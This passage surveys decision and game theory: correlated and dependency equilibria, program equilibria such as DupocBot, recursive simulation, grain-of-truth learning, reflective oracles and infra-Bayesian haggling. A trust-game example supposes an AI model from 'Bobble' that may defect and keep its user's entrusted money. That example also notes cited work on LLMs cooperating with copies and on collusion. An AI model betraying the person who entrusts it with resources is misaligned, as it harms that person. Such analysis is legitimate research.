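He also describes an election in which EDT's reasoning looks strange. You are conscientious but support the liberal candidate, while most conscientious people support the conservative. Your voting is evidence that other conscientious people will vote too, which is bad news for your candidate, so EDT recommends staying at home. CDT probably recommends this too, but only because voting takes time and one vote is unlikely to change the result.

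The comparison with a population fits less well when the other player is an exact copy of you, because the copy's choice predicts yours in particular. CDT still recommends defecting against a copy. Neal's causalist takes one box when the predictor in Newcomb's problem simulates her, because she may be the simulation and wants the real participant to get the money. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, whichever copy she is, cooperating costs her $1,000 and benefits only the other copy. The same argument would work there only if she cared about the other copy's winnings.

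### Correlation in game theory

Defection is each player's dominant strategy, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Nash equilibrium assumes that the players choose independently, but correlated equilibrium allows their acts to be correlated. A device draws a recommendation for each player from a known joint distribution and shows each player only their own. In equilibrium, no player can gain by disobeying if the others obey.

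A traffic light is an example. Suppose two drivers at a junction get 6 each if both wait and 0 each if both go. If only one goes, that driver gets 7 and the other gets 2. The light selects "both wait", "only you go" or "only the other driver goes" with equal probability. If your signal is "wait", the other driver is equally likely to be waiting or going, so you average 4 by waiting and 3.5 by going. If your signal is "go", the other driver is waiting, so you get 7 by going and 6 by waiting. You therefore obey and average 5, compared with about 4.67 if both drivers randomise independently in equilibrium.

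No such device can produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Even if it always gives both players the same recommendation, a player who hears "cooperate" gains $1,000 by defecting. A correlated equilibrium can represent acts that are correlated because of a shared signal, but not the possibility that you and the other player would disobey together, because, like CDT, it holds the other player's behaviour fixed when you consider disobeying.

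The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proposed dependency equilibria, in which each player instead evaluates an act by its expected payoff conditional on choosing it. If the players are almost certain to act alike, cooperating is worth nearly $1,000,000 and defecting little more than $1,000, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. But mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and the concept doesn't determine how strongly the players' acts should be correlated. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) makes the degree of similarity part of the game. For some Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium when similarity is above a threshold, and mutual defection is the only one below it.

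### Players that read each other's code

Cooperation can also be stable without any appeal to evidence if the players are programs that can read each other's code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines a program game as one in which each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and returns an act. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the concept of a program equilibrium in 2004, which is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

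A simple program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets $1,000,000. If only one does, the program defects and the other player gets at most $1,000. CDT therefore also recommends submitting this program if you expect the other player to do so, because your choice of program affects what the other program reads. However, both players submitting programs that always defect is also an equilibrium.

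The text comparison is fragile, since one extra space in the code would cause both programs to defect. DupocBot avoids this by searching for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. A version of Löb's theorem guarantees that two copies of DupocBot will find these proofs if they search far enough, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) lists all the program equilibria for a fixed library of programs that includes DupocBot. They fall into three groups, with mutual cooperation occurring with probability 1, 11/18 or 0. DupocBot is the only program that both players use in every fully cooperative equilibrium.

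Players can also learn about each other by watching simulations of themselves. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), the two players may watch a simulation of their own game before they act, the simulated players may have watched another simulation, and so on. If the probability *p* of a further simulation is the same at every level, the original game with these simulations is equivalent to an infinitely repeated game with discount factor *p*.

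With the dollar payoffs, both players can sustain cooperation by defecting whenever they have seen a defection in a simulation, provided that *p* is at least 0.001. Defecting gains you $1,000 if you are real, but you may be in a simulation that the real players are watching. The equivalence also means that the folk theorem for repeated games applies. Any achievable outcome that gives each player more than they could guarantee alone can be an equilibrium if *p* is high enough, so mutual cooperation is one of many equilibria.

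### When only one player can simulate

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to find out what the other will do. In one example, Alice can entrust $100,000 to an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If the assistant cooperates, it earns $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. If it defects, Bobble keeps all $150,000. Without simulation, Alice refuses in every equilibrium because she expects Bobble to defect.

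If Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate Bobble, there is a new equilibrium in which Bobble defects with probability 0.07. Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts Bobble without simulating. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000 compared with no deal. Alice can't simulate every time in equilibrium, because Bobble would then never defect and she would be wasting her $7,000.

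If the cost of simulation falls, Bobble defects less often, and at a cost of zero it always cooperates. Alice still simulates with probability 5/6, because this keeps Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting. If someone pays Alice to simulate, she always does so, and the game becomes one in which Bobble commits to an act and Alice responds.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can make both players better off in a broad class of trust games. In zero-sum games it can help only the simulator, and in games where cooperation depends on privacy it can harm both players.

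Being simulated doesn't help you in the Prisoner's Dilemma if the simulator always chooses the best response to what it learns, as Kovařík and colleagues assume. The best response to a cooperator is to defect, so you gain nothing by letting the other player see that you will cooperate. Newcomb's predictor follows a rule that pays one-boxers, but a second player has a reason to defect and keep the $1,000.

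### The grain-of-truth problem

If the players can't read or simulate each other, they have to learn from repeated play. Two Bayesian players then face the grain-of-truth problem. Each plays a best response to its beliefs about the other, but that response may not be among the strategies the other considers possible.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that uses the 0.75 and 0.25 payoffs above. The players choose from a class of strategies in which a player cooperates until a certain round, or until the other defects, and then defects forever. This class is suitable because it contains the best response to any beliefs over it. Two Bayesian players with such beliefs end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

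Adding one strategy, tit-for-tat, breaks this property. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. After both players have defected, a player who thinks the other may be playing tit-for-tat might cooperate once to restore cooperation, which no strategy in the enlarged class would do.

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players in a repeated game eventually play approximately a Nash equilibrium if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. John Nachbar later showed how hard this condition is to meet. According to Norman's *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (2022), Nachbar's result is that in most games, the beliefs needed to learn every strategy in a restricted set lead to best responses outside that set. Norman requires only that players be able to learn *optimal* play, and shows that consistent beliefs are then possible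 in some of these games, including coordination games.

### Reflective oracles

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found a much larger class that contains its own best responses. If two programs run each other to see what the other will do, neither ever finishes. To avoid this, the researchers give every program access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that can be asked whether a program will produce a given output with probability greater than some number. The oracle must answer correctly unless the true probability equals that number, in which case it may answer at random.

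This freedom prevents paradoxes. Consider a program that asks the oracle which of two acts it is more likely to choose, then chooses the other one. Any definite answer would be false, so the oracle answers at random with equal probabilities. The program is then equally likely to choose either act, and neither answer is wrong. A consistent model can therefore include an agent that tries to defy its own predictor, but the agent's choice will be unpredictable.

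The resulting class contains every strategy that an ordinary computer can run, together with the Bayesian best responses to beliefs over the class. No computer can implement the oracle exactly. A program can approximate one ever more closely, but it can't compute how close its current approximation is.

A grain of truth doesn't guarantee that agents will reach an equilibrium if they also have to learn what game they are playing. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein show this with matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Each agent has a "dogmatic" prior, under which departing from its routine will almost certainly bring zero reward forever. One agent repeats a fixed sequence and the other always shows the same side. For example, if the first repeats heads, heads, tails and the second always shows heads, the agent that wants the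 coins to differ loses two rounds in three. It could do better by changing its routine, but it believes that doing so would almost certainly end its rewards. Both agents maximize expected reward under their own beliefs, but they never reach an equilibrium.

Thompson sampling solves this by making agents explore. An agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. If every agent does this, and their hypotheses are the environments that programs with the oracle can generate, the probability that each is playing nearly a best response approaches 1. This holds in any computable game, even if the agents don't initially know its rules. But they learn only about situations that arise, so they may still respond badly in others.

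Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues corrected and extended this work in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). They say that the 2016 paper neither fully stated nor proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game but not each other's strategies. They supply a solution, showing that ordinary Bayesian players also approach a Nash equilibrium in that case, even if they don't know that the others are Bayesian. In matching pennies, impatient players end up randomising almost evenly, even though a Bayesian always has a best response that doesn't randomise. Nachbar's impossibility result doesn't apply, because it assumes that a deterministic strategy in the class can always imitate a random one, and this class contains random strategies that no deterministic strategy in it can imitate.

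All the players must use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify, but suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Kosoy and Pathak still consider finding a general and natural class an open problem. The two groups seem to disagree mostly about how natural a shared oracle is, since the construction does satisfy the grain-of-truth condition.

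Reaching a Nash equilibrium also doesn't ensure cooperation, because mutual defection is an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In known games, Wyeth and colleagues' players treat each other's strategies as independent, so being alike gives them no reason to cooperate.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, drop the assumption of independence. Their agents use reflective oracles to predict everything, including their own acts. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent, so an agent's act can be evidence about what similar agents will do. Under a prior that favours simple universes, some correlation between agents appears automatically, because one program that runs in two places has a shorter description than two unrelated programs. These agents use EDT-style reasoning and can cooperate with an exact copy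 in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

If the agents' priors contain a grain of truth, the agents converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each responds optimally to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. Those beliefs could still be wrong about acts that the agent never tries. For example, two copies that always defect might never learn that if one cooperated, the other would too.

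### Haggling

An infra-Bayesian player doesn't need a hypothesis that fully describes the other player. If it knows only the payoffs, it can guarantee itself the maximin payoff of $1,000 a round by defecting. By the folk theorem, any average payoff above this is possible in some equilibrium if the players are patient enough, so the guarantee barely narrows down the payoffs two such players will get. They can also secure it without learning anything about each other.

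Kosoy's proposal for doing better is the subject of the forum post *Infra-Bayesian haggling*. Each player has a finite set of partial hypotheses about how the other may respond, including one under which anything can happen. It then follows these steps:

1. It discards the hypotheses that its observations have contradicted.
2. Among the rest, it finds those that promise the highest guaranteed payoff.
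3. It picks one of these according to its prior and follows the best policy for it.
4. When an observation contradicts that hypothesis, it starts again.

As in Kosoy's algorithm for robust bandits, the player is optimistic about which hypothesis is true but assumes the worst within each one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players begin by defecting, each hoping the other will always cooperate. They soon see that this is false and try slightly less ambitious hypotheses. Their demands keep falling until both can be met at the same time.

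The players still have to start cooperating in the same round. The post addresses this with "password" hypotheses, such as "if I play defect, cooperate, cooperate, the other player will then cooperate for as long as I do". If both players finish their passwords in the same round, each sees the other cooperate and neither hypothesis ever fails. If they finish in different rounds, one of them sees a defection and tries something else. The post argues that players with enough passwords of varied lengths will probably finish in the same round before they run out of passwords.

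The post conjectures that two players will settle into one of two patterns. In the first, they reach a nearly Pareto-efficient outcome. (An outcome is Pareto-efficient if neither player could do better without the other doing worse.) In the second, one player falls back on its maximin strategy and the other plays a best response. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the second pattern is mutual defection.

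Pareto-efficient outcomes can also be very unequal. Suppose you always cooperate and the other player cooperates in only one round out of 100. You then average $10,000 a round and the other player averages $1,000,990. This outcome is efficient, and you get ten times what you could guarantee yourself. But compared with full cooperation, you lose $990,000 a round and the other player gains only $990. According to the post, similar players can be expected to reach mutual cooperation, while a player whose prior contains fewer ambitious hypotheses can be expected to lower its demands sooner and get less.

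The post proves only that a player eventually gets at least the payoff that any true hypothesis in its set guarantees. The argument for efficient outcomes is an informal sketch. It covers a simplified model without probabilistic hypotheses and requires both players to use this kind of optimistic algorithm. The model also assumes that no mistake is permanent. An opponent that defects forever after a single defection would violate this assumption. A haggling player starts by defecting, so its first move would end any chance of cooperation with such an opponent. With more than two players, coalitions complicate the analysis.

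Kosoy acknowledges that haggling looks more like trial and error than like learning how another mind works. It also needs repeated play, whereas Lewis's prisoners choose only once. She has suggested that an agent could haggle in thought before a single encounter, using computing time in place of rounds. She has said she has only vague ideas about how to solve the case where agents meet once, can read each other's code and have to learn from experience what code means.
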